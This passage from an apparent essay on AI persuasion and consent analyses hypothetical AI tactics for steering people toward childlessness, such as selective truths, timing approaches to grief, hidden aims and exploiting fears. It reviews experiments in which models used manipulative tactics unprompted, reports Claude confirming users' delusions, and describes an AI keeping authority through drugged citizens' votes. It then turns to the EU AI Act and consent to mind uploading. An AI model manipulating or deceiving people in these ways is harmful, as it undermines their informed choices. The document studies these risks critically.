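- **Selected truths:** it tells her only the points in favour and lets her think they are a fair sample.
- **Approach during grief:** it waits until the week after her brother's funeral to raise the subject.
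- **Personal tailoring:** it learns from her messages that she fears becoming as exhausted as her mother was, and it starts with that.
- **Concealed aim:** it gives her sound arguments but claims to have no stake in her decision.
- **Constant repetition:** it openly makes the same honest argument every evening for a year, though she has asked it to stop.

The table shows whether each account would call the tactic manipulation.

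| Tactic | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | No | No | No | No | No, if the AI chose it to show her reasons |
| Selected truths | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless she could easily find out | Yes, if the AI chose the points for their effect |
| Approach during grief | Only if she is too upset to reason | Yes, if the AI expects grief to distort her view | No | Yes, unless the timing is obvious to her | Yes, if the AI chose the week for its effect |
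| Personal tailoring | No | Only if the AI gives her fear more weight than it thinks the fear deserves | No | Yes, unless she knows about it | Only if the AI chose her fear for its effect, not its relevance |
| Concealed aim | No | Yes, because she wrongly thinks the AI is neutral | No | Yes, if hidden intentions count | Only if the AI chose the arguments just because they work |
| Constant repetition | Only if familiarity alone persuades her | Only if the AI means her to overrate the argument | Yes | No | Yes, because the two-hundredth hearing gives her no new reason |

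Personal tailoring is the hardest to judge because a good doctor also adapts what she says to her patient. A woman who dreads exhaustion has a real reason to think about it before having a baby. But if an AI searched ten years of her messages for whatever would move her most, it would be using her fear to push her toward a decision. We could check whether it also mentioned reassuring facts, such as that her partner, unlike her father, does half the housework.

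Whether the woman validly consented depends less on the accounts than on what she would have done if she had known how the AI picked its points, timing and examples. If she would still have chosen childlessness, those picks probably made no difference to her decision. If she would have changed her mind, she has not validly consented. This test works well for everything in the table except repetition, which she already knows about. For repetition, we have to ask whether she agreed or merely gave in, as we would with the patient who took the drug to please his doctor.

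### Can a manipulated choice still be her own?

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She points out that a manipulator usually leaves his victim to make her own choice, and depends on her making it. She also denies that an autonomous person would always want to be free of manipulation. People falling in love arrange their appearance, hide their faults and pretend to be less eager than they are, and few of us would want courtship without any of this. Cohen similarly argues that manipulation is often but not inherently bad, since it also smooths over awkwardness and puts nervous people at ease.

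One reply is that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's own aims, which false beliefs make harder. Someone who marries for companionship and discovers that her husband's warmth was an act made a choice, but it didn't serve her aims. Another reply is that people who enjoy flirtation have accepted some pretence, so it doesn't wrong them.

Even if Buss is right about autonomy, it doesn't follow that consent obtained by trickery is valid. Suppose a seller hides the damp in his house behind a wardrobe. The buyer still chooses freely between this house and others, and we may even blame her for not having a survey done. But the seller can't hold her to the bargain as if he had dealt with her honestly. Similarly, an AI that tricked a woman into releasing it from a duty can't rely on her agreement, even if the decision was in some sense hers.

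Sophie Gibert holds, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right. Her view suits an inquiry into rights because anyone who accepts it must say which right a manipulative AI has infringed. If a medical AI withholds the risks of sterilisation from a patient, it infringes her right to know what the surgeon will do to her. It is harder to name a right that an AI infringes by mentioning motherhood's burdens to a grieving woman, unless people have a right that others not exploit their grief. The difficulty for Gibert's view is finding such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation without inventing one for the purpose.

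Good intentions don't settle whether manipulation is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into leaving. The friend may be doing the right thing, although it would have been better to do it honestly. But he is helping her keep to a choice she had already made, whereas an AI that manipulates people into childlessness because it thinks they will be happier is making the choice for them.

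### Who steers a change in values?

The cases so far involve single decisions, but an AI might also affect what people care about over decades. It then becomes less reliable to ask what someone would have chosen if she had known, because she may now endorse whatever was done to her. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that AI systems are increasingly able to change them. Her sequence of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, divides such changes into legitimate and illegitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how the change happened rather than on whether the new values are better, since the answer to that may depend on whether they are judged by the person's old values or her new ones.

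Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually he comes to appreciate the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz. It uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love the music.
- Finley has no particular feelings about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, shows them video after video about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed.

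All three end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste itself can't explain why Elsa's case is disturbing. Ammann thinks the difference is how far each of them steered the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have quit at any time, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to quit, even if she went to the first meeting freely.

Finley's case is somewhere in between. Nobody forced them to watch, but they didn't set out to discover jazz, and the company designed the system mainly to make money. Such systems can also encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to stop and reflect. Ammann considers this case partly legitimate and partly not. Many people who change their minds about having children after years with an AI companion would probably be in Finley's position.

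To apply her test to them, we would look for ways the user could steer. Would the companion stop discussing children if he told it to? Could he see how its conversations had changed over the year? Did he have friends who disagreed with it? If he had all of these and still slowly lost interest in fatherhood, he would look more like Daniel. A man whose companion has gradually become his only friend looks more like Elsa, even though he can switch it off.

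The test can be too strict. A heroin addict may do well to enter a locked clinic for a month because he couldn't otherwise stick with treatment. Perhaps his decision to enter counts as steering, but then we need to know how long one decision can cover. Ammann accepts that her standard would forbid some changes we would later be glad of. She would not press a button that made everyone peaceful unless people could back out. She also calls self-determination a starting point and says she still has to test it against parenting and education, where adults shape children's values before the children can steer anything.

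Ammann warns that forbidding AI systems to influence anyone's wish for children at all can also be a wrong. A society that stopped people from exploring new ways of living would take away their freedom to shape their own lives, even if it never made them want anything new. She gives several reasons to protect that freedom, including John Stuart Mill's argument that we should keep our ability to change our minds because we have so often been wrong about what is valuable.

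An AI could block such changes by accident. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If it recommends only hobbies that fit his current values, he may never find one he would have learned to love. She connects this with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which a simple measure draws people's attention away from everything it leaves out. For example, students who care about their grades may stop noticing whether they are curious.

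The same could happen with the wish to have children. Suppose a woman once told her assistant that she hoped to be a mother, and for ten years it has quietly filtered out books by people who are happy without children. It has preserved her wish, but she has never had the chance to test it. If AI systems did this to everyone, they could keep the birth rate up by methods as objectionable as those that might push it down.

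### Pressure to have children

Perhaps people's wish for children was never free. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, defend antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong. They think life has no inherent meaning, so parents invent one by having children. For this to work, the children must grow up to find meaning in having children too. Parents therefore teach them, before they are old enough to question it, to expect to become parents.

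Häyry and Sukenick call this manipulation and say it violates a child's right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off reasonable and harmless choices she might make as an adult. Parents have to make many decisions for their children, but a child who was taught French or the piano can easily give it up as an adult. Häyry and Sukenick think hardly anyone shakes off the expectation of parenthood. They see a sign of its power in the fact that people still have children even though contraception lets them have sex without pregnancy.

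That evidence is weak, because people who freely want children would behave the same way. Häyry and Sukenick say that the urge to reproduce has deep roots in human minds, so parents can't be its only source. The charge is also too broad, because if parental encouragement always made a wish unfree, people couldn't validly consent to a marriage, career or religion that their parents encouraged. But some families make childlessness almost unthinkable, and a daughter who expects her mother to disown her for not having children is under pressure by any definition.

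So an AI that argues for childlessness may be talking to people who have heard only the other side. Suppose relatives have already told the man twenty true points against childlessness, and that is why he gives it only 10 per cent credence. Hearing the AI's twenty selected points in favour would then leave him better informed. Whether a one-sided message misleads someone depends on what he has already heard, so an AI has a reason to ask him.

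The lack of a neutral starting point doesn't justify more manipulation, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door to make him miss his interview. Likewise, every child grows up among influences that nobody chose, but this doesn't entitle an AI to add others that it has chosen for their effect.

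Häyry and Sukenick mostly agree. They favour rational persuasion and reject imposing antinatalism on people, because this would attack the freedom that they accuse parents of denying. They quote a father, Danny Shine, who tells his own children that he doesn't want them to have any and admits that it is "tough for them", and they regard this as an imposition too. They are less careful about machines. In a thought experiment where humanity has already decided to stop reproducing, they say they would welcome a benevolent computer that ended reproduction. The decision is supposed to make this acceptable, but they also say that humanity made it in a momentary conviction and might later resist. If people changed their minds, the computer would need their consent again.

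### Bypassing deliberation with permission

Jonas objects to some ways of changing people even if they consent. In his 1972 lecture he considers drugs that would make schoolchildren eager to learn, electrodes that would calm aggression, and direct brain stimulation that would make people content whatever their lives were like. He does not object to relieving psychiatric patients of distressing symptoms. But he thinks that when we use such a mechanism to avoid dealing with a human problem in a human way, we take something from "the dignity of personal selfhood", whether or not the person agreed.

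Suppose a couple have decided not to have children but still long for them. An AI offers each of them an implant that removes the longing. The AI explains exactly what the implant does, and they can have it taken out whenever they like. They think about it for six months and accept. Nobody has tricked or pressured them, and they controlled the change throughout, so the case seems to pass Ammann's test. Jonas would still object, because the couple have removed a feeling they might have worked through, perhaps by grieving or changing their minds.

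Jonas's objection is weaker here than he suggests. The couple deliberated and used the implant to carry out their decision, much as a smoker who has decided to quit might use a nicotine patch. If they lost some dignity, they accepted that loss for themselves, so it doesn't follow that the AI violated their rights. Jonas may have shown that something valuable disappears when people manage their feelings this way. That would be a reason to hesitate before accepting the implant, and perhaps for a government not to encourage it.

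The objection is stronger if the implant affects the judgement that later consent depends on. Suppose the citizens of a country give an AI authority for ten years, and many feel uneasy about it. They agree to take a drug that makes them content with whoever governs them. After ten years the AI asks them to renew its authority, and almost everyone votes yes. When they first took the drug, they knew what it would do, and each of them can stop at any time. But they would have voted yes however badly the AI had governed, so the vote can't show that they still consent. To find out, they would have to stop taking the drug for long enough that they could feel dissatisfied, and then vote again.

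## What studies of AI persuasion show about free agreement

An AI could get people to stop having children without a drug or implant if it could talk them into it. Researchers have measured how much one conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, and what makes some conversations more persuasive than others. They have found that AI persuades people very well, but it is much harder to tell from their experiments whether the people it persuaded agreed freely.

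### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 paid volunteers. In the first three, each volunteer rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Volunteers weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

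The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The human canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
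| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't reliably make them more persuasive.

Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human.

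Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the claims were false.

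In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

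The fading of an AI's persuasive effect matters less when a choice is permanent. Someone who changes her mind about a tax can change her mind back later, but a woman who is sterilised a week after talking to an AI usually can't undo the operation. For her, the strength of the effect on the day she signed the consent form matters most. A long enough waiting period would help, but in an earlier experiment, described below, more than a third of the effect remained after a month, about as long as Americans must wait for a federally funded sterilisation.

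The findings about policy views may not apply to views about having children. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and most people have thought about whether they want a family for far longer than about any of the ten proposals. But a person might discuss her future with an AI hundreds of times, and nobody in these experiments had repeated conversations over many months.

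### Facts, tailoring and training

People often worry that AI will persuade them by learning their weaknesses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation of AI persuasion along with several others. They had 76,977 British adults talk about politics with one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and together covered 707 political issues.

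Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its average persuasive effect, and no method of tailoring its arguments added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy in the study did.

Training also affected how persuasive the models were. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. They also trained a second model to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion most, and had it choose from at least twelve drafts at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. A system that picks each reply for its effect in this way is a careless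 manipulator in Klenk's sense.

The settings that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

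The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people any better. The false claims probably appear because a model that has to produce claim after claim runs short of true ones, not because it uses them as a strategy. That is somewhat reassuring, but a man who decides against having children after hearing twenty claims, six of them false, is badly misinformed even if nobody set out to mislead him.

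The result on tailoring also has limits, because the models had only a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. Ten years of someone's messages would show an AI companion what she fears and whom she trusts. The finding is good evidence against the idea that a few demographic facts let an AI control people, but it doesn't show what an AI could do with that much personal information.

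### Experiments with manipulative AI

An AI can persuade people without manipulating them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure persuasion and manipulation separately. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on questions of public policy, investment and health.

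They divided the participants into three groups:

- One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone.
- The third read one-sided information cards and didn't talk with an AI.

Afterwards, people could act on their views, for example by signing a petition, donating part of a bonus or investing it. The petitions, charities and funds were made up, and the researchers said so at the end.

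In the policy conversations, the researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model instructed to manipulate used at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of its replies. The other model did so in 8.8 per cent, without being asked to. Both models changed more minds about policy than the cards did and got more people to sign petitions, but the first model did no better than the second.

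That result shows why nobody can detect manipulation from a shift in opinion alone. A researcher who saw only the ratings before and after these conversations couldn't tell which group had talked with the model instructed to manipulate them.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned some other group. These are correlations, so the model may have turned to guilt only when someone was already resisting. The AI had the most effect on investment decisions and the least on health, where one version of it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Because results varied by subject, its effect on policy opinions may not predict its effect on family plans.

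Counts of manipulative tactics are uncertain. The researchers used an AI model as the judge, and it matched expert labels on about 95 per cent of clear examples but agreed with ordinary human raters on only 57 per cent of borderline ones. Even with written definitions, raters evidently disagree about where manipulation begins, as philosophers do.

### What happens in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use AI in private, rather than in an experiment they know they are taking part in. The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. An AI classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

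They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking jobs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view.

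A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion:

- **Beliefs:** the AI confirms a delusion or invents information.
- **Values:** the user asks the AI to decide what is right or who is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the user lets the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages, and follows it closely.

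Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the first rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, a category that probably includes most conversations about having children.

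The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or moved house because of them. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values. Several had sent a partner a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of distorted values, but they could have detected one only if the user had noticed the change and mentioned it in the same conversation.

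In most of the worrying conversations, users willingly asked Claude whether they were wrong, whether a partner loved them or what they should say next, and then accepted the answer without being pushed. On most accounts this isn't manipulation, and a person can freely decide to take advice. But it suggests how people might hand over authority without any persuasion, by asking for one more verdict each day.

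In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received approving ratings more often than average. So did conversations in which people had actually come to believe something false. Approval fell below average only where values or actions had actually been distorted, and those cases often included regret. Satisfied users may therefore not yet have noticed that their beliefs were distorted. This would matter a great deal if an AI's developer offered high satisfaction as proof that people had freely accepted the AI's advice.

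The study covers real conversations about things people care about, which no experiment does. But it has no comparison group. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may have thought so before he opened Claude, and might have grown more certain without it. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Their figures describe one company's product, and that company's own model did the rating.

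### How a study could test for free agreement

Researchers can tell people afterwards how an AI influenced them and let them choose again, to find out what they would have chosen had they known.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, and participants' belief in them rose. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and had another copy of it rebut each false claim. Belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. So participants did not stand by their new beliefs once they knew how they had acquired them. But they also heard what was wrong with the AI's claims, so some may have changed their minds because of the rebuttal and others because they were annoyed at being tricked.

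In two other experiments, researchers tell people about an AI's hidden incentive after they have talked to it. Participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) get advice from the AI and say what they think it was trying to achieve. The researchers then reveal the incentive and ask participants again how far they would rely on the advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the researchers ask people after the reveal whether the incentive was morally wrong. The question about relying on the advice is more useful for judging consent, because someone can think an AI behaved badly and still be glad she listened to it.

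*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people talked with a chatbot. Beforehand, some saw a label saying that it was an AI, some saw a disclosure that it was meant to persuade them, and some saw neither. Disclosing the intention to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. The AI label could have told few people anything new, since 98 per cent of those without the label knew that they were talking with an AI. Only 79 per cent of the people who saw the disclosure of intent remembered it afterwards, so a line of text may not be enough.

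None of these experiments tested a lasting choice about children, uploading or rule by AI. To study childlessness, researchers could recruit 3,000 adults who are unsure whether they want children and divide them into three equal groups. An AI would tell the first group that it favours childlessness, then give them twenty true points for it and twenty against. It would tell the second group that it is neutral, but give them only the twenty points in favour. The third group would talk with it about gardening. Everyone would then learn what the AI was doing and hear any points they missed. Three months later, they would all say again whether they want children.

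Suppose the first group moves 6 points towards childlessness and the second moves 14, but three months later both are 5 points above the gardeners. Then most of the second group's shift depended on what the AI had concealed, and the shift that remained is about as large as an honest argument would have produced.

If the second group stays at 12, their new view may still be the result of manipulation. By then both groups have heard the same forty points and know the same facts about the AI. If their views still differ by 7 points, the difference comes from what they heard first and whom they trusted at the time, and neither is a reason to remain childless. Without the first group, the researchers couldn't tell this leftover influence from real agreement. They also need the gardeners, because some people would change their minds in three months anyway and others would react to the disclosure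 itself.

No ethics committee should let researchers trick people into sterilisation, so such a study would have to measure intentions and tell participants the truth before they acted on them. It would also miss slow changes in what people want. Someone whose wishes have shifted over ten years of using the same AI might learn exactly how it happened and not mind.

### The line in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on it, which, as Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, are not binding. For the ban to apply, a system must meet several conditions together:

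1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines require only that the system use manipulative techniques, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. The ban can therefore cover a system that learned to frighten people because frightened people signed up, even if no engineer intended this.

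The third condition is close to the test for valid consent, but the fourth, significant harm, is not part of that test. Article 5 bans an AI from tricking someone only if significant harm is at least likely. The guidelines count physical, psychological and financial harm, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the relevant factors, including how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is. A woman whom an AI tricked into sterilisation would have a strong case. A couple who heard only one side, never tried for a child and are living comfortably would find it much harder to show significant harm. The harm from a permanent transfer of authority might not appear until it was too late for the ban to help.

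The guidelines also protect "lawful persuasion". According to DLA Piper, a system may appeal to reason or emotion as long as its purpose and workings are transparent. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative. A separate, broader duty requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but people can know this without knowing its purpose.

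### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish their own rules. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has barred them from steering users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits it to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, as a warning sign. Google's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to the European law, because it covers whether a model's power to manipulate could lead to severe harm on a large scale.

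The first two documents are stricter than Article 5 because a model can break them without harming anyone. The warning sign in Anthropic's rules is nearly the same as the test an experimenter runs by revealing a hidden motive. But the companies write and interpret these rules and can change them, and a user who thinks a model has broken them usually has nowhere to appeal.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Sharma and colleagues found Claude confirming people's delusions about persecution, though nobody at Anthropic had asked it to. These rules also mainly govern what a model does on its own initiative. A campaign for childlessness could openly ask an AI to write one-sided leaflets, as it might ask a human copywriter, and the agenda would be the campaign's. In the 2026 experiments on debaters and canvassers, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI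 all argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them.

### Tactics that the rules leave out

Grief is one gap in the AI Act's protections. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Grief isn't obviously any of these. An AI that waited to talk to a woman about motherhood until the week after her brother's funeral might still break the Act's rule against manipulative techniques, but only if someone could also show that significant harm was likely.

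The European ban is also hard to apply to an honest argument repeated openly every evening, since nothing is concealed. None of these rules stops a company from making a companion so enjoyable that its users lose interest in starting a family, as long as it doesn't deceive them or exploit their weaknesses.

The largest gap in the law and the companies' rules is that neither limits how much an AI may say, although giving people many claims was the method that worked best in the experiments. An AI can state its aim and say only true things, yet still give someone 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, far more than she could check or answer. Of the measures Hackenburg and colleagues tried against the AI in 2026, only slowing it to a debater's pace removed its lead.

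## What a person must know to consent to uploading

Even if a company truthfully answered every question a customer asked about uploading, she might still not know whether she would survive it. A patient having her appendix out knows that she will wake up if all goes well. If an upload goes well, someone will wake up who remembers signing the consent form, but philosophers disagree about whether that person will be the customer.

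### Three procedures called uploading

In a 2010 essay, the philosopher David Chalmers describes three ways of moving a mind into a computer:

- **Destructive uploading:** technicians freeze a brain, cut it into thin layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the results into a computer model.
- **Gradual uploading:** tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take their place one at a time, until a computer does all the work.
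- **Non-destructive uploading:** a scanner records the brain in enough detail to copy it and leaves the original unharmed.

Agreeing to one kind of uploading is not agreeing to the others. Suppose a woman with incurable cancer buys a non-destructive scan to escape it. She will wake in the same body, still with cancer, while an upload remembers buying the scan and believes it worked. Gradual uploading lets a person stop partway, whereas no one can back out of destructive uploading once the cutting starts. If technicians replace 1 per cent of her brain each month, as in one of Chalmers's examples, she can back out in any month for eight years.

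Nobody can yet upload a human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Such mapping also requires a dead brain.

Work on fruit flies is much further along. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems claimed in March 2026 to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, denies that anyone has uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, and the 2024 model that Eon built on gave every neuron the same settings. According to the Allen Institute's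 *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

A company could also sell something that isn't uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it works by the same internal causes as the brain it copies. A chatbot trained on someone's diary may write just as she does, but if her sister asks it about a childhood holiday that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. A customer needs to know whether she is buying an emulation or a model that only imitates her.

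### Would it be her?

Whether someone survives uploading depends on whether the upload is conscious and is the same person. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, destructive uploading leaves a machine that talks like the person but isn't conscious.

Chalmers thinks that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with parts that do exactly the same job. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems incredible, or fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. He finds it far more plausible that consciousness would remain. The argument works only if a computer can duplicate everything relevant that a neuron does, which nobody has shown.

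Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the person who was uploaded. On the biological view of personal identity, a person survives only if her brain or body does, so destructive uploading kills her. On the psychological view, she survives if someone later has the right kind of continuity with her, through memories and other mental states that grow out of her own. She could therefore survive destructive uploading.

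Chalmers shows how hard it is to choose between these views. Suppose a scanner makes an upload of Dave without harming him. Most people would say that the man in the original body is still Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends. But if the upload isn't Dave while that body lives, it is hard to see how destroying the body would turn the upload into Dave.

Now suppose that technicians replace Dave's brain gradually, 1 per cent each month. He surely survives the first month, and no later month seems different. If he can survive a replacement that takes a hundred months, perhaps he can survive one that takes an hour or a second. This argument implies that Dave survives destructive uploading, which contradicts the argument about the copy. Chalmers leans towards survival, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to upload destructively.

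Derek Parfit thought that identity was not what mattered in survival. If surgeons put each half of Dave's brain into a different body, it would be awkward to say that both resulting people were Dave. Yet each would be related to him in the way that makes ordinary survival worth having. On this view, a customer who knows that the upload will inherit her memories and character already knows the most important thing about her future. But the company needs the customer's own consent, and she may reject Parfit's view if she cares whether she herself will still exist.

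Someone who signs a consent form could therefore be agreeing to go on living in a computer or agreeing to die and leave a copy. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling it death, 27.5 per cent called it survival, and 18.4 per cent gave some other answer. They were more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter (40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival), which suggests that part of their doubt about uploading is about computers.

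A company would be misleading its customers if it told them that the question of whether people survive uploading was settled. But the survey doesn't show that uploading has a 54 per cent chance of killing someone. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed it, and Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that majority opinion among philosophers is a guide to the truth.

### If she expects to survive and doesn't

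Suppose the biological view is true, and a woman agrees to destructive uploading because she expects to wake up in a computer. The scan kills her. If people can waive their right not to be killed, as a patient who asks for euthanasia does, did she waive hers by agreeing to the scan?

English courts have distinguished mistakes about what an act is from ignorance of its risks. In *R v Williams* (1923), a court upheld the conviction of a singing teacher who had sex with a pupil after persuading her that it was an operation to help her breathing. She had not consented, because she was mistaken about what kind of act it was. *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981) concerned a woman whose leg went numb after injections for pain. The judge held that a patient who understands in broad terms what a doctor will do has consented, even if the doctor fails to mention a risk. Such a patient may sue for negligence,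 but not for being touched without consent.

A company would argue that its customer, like the woman with the numb leg, was wrong only about the outcome, because she knew that technicians would slice her brain and start a computer model. Her family could reply that she thought she was moving when she was dying, so she was as wrong about the nature of the act as the singing pupil was. Both descriptions fit, so the legal distinction between mistakes about an act's nature and mistakes about its outcome doesn't decide the case.

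Whether a person knew that uploading might kill her matters more to her consent than whether she expected to survive. Nearly everyone who dies under anaesthetic expected to wake up, but the surgeon hasn't wronged a patient who knew the risk and accepted it. Similarly, a woman who knows why many philosophers think uploading is death, but disagrees and goes ahead, has accepted the chance that she is wrong. If she has never heard of the dispute, she hasn't accepted that chance, and her consent is invalid if she would have refused had she known.

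On the biological view, the woman is dead and the upload is a different person, so it can't make her consent valid afterwards or waive her claim. This is true even if the upload is delighted with its new life and signs a statement forgiving the company.

Whether a customer validly consented to uploading is separate from whether anyone is to blame. If a nurse switches two patients' wristbands and a surgeon operates on the wrong man, the surgeon infringes that man's right not to be cut open, even though he wasn't careless. Similarly, if every textbook wrongly taught that people were certain to survive uploading, the customer and the company could make the same innocent mistake. Her consent would then be defective even though nobody had deceived her.

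If an AI tells a customer that uploading is just like moving to a new house, it has caused her mistake and can't rely on her agreement. Staying silent about a mistake can be as bad as causing it. In *Appleton v Garrett* (1996), a dentist had done unnecessary work on his patients for profit. An English court held that they had not really consented, because he had deliberately kept from them that their teeth didn't need it. If a customer tells an AI that scientists have proved people wake up after uploading, and it simply books her appointment, it is exploiting her ignorance as the dentist exploited his patients'. The AI couldn't easily claim that it shared her mistake, because arguments on both sides have been in print for decades.

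### A bet on staying alive

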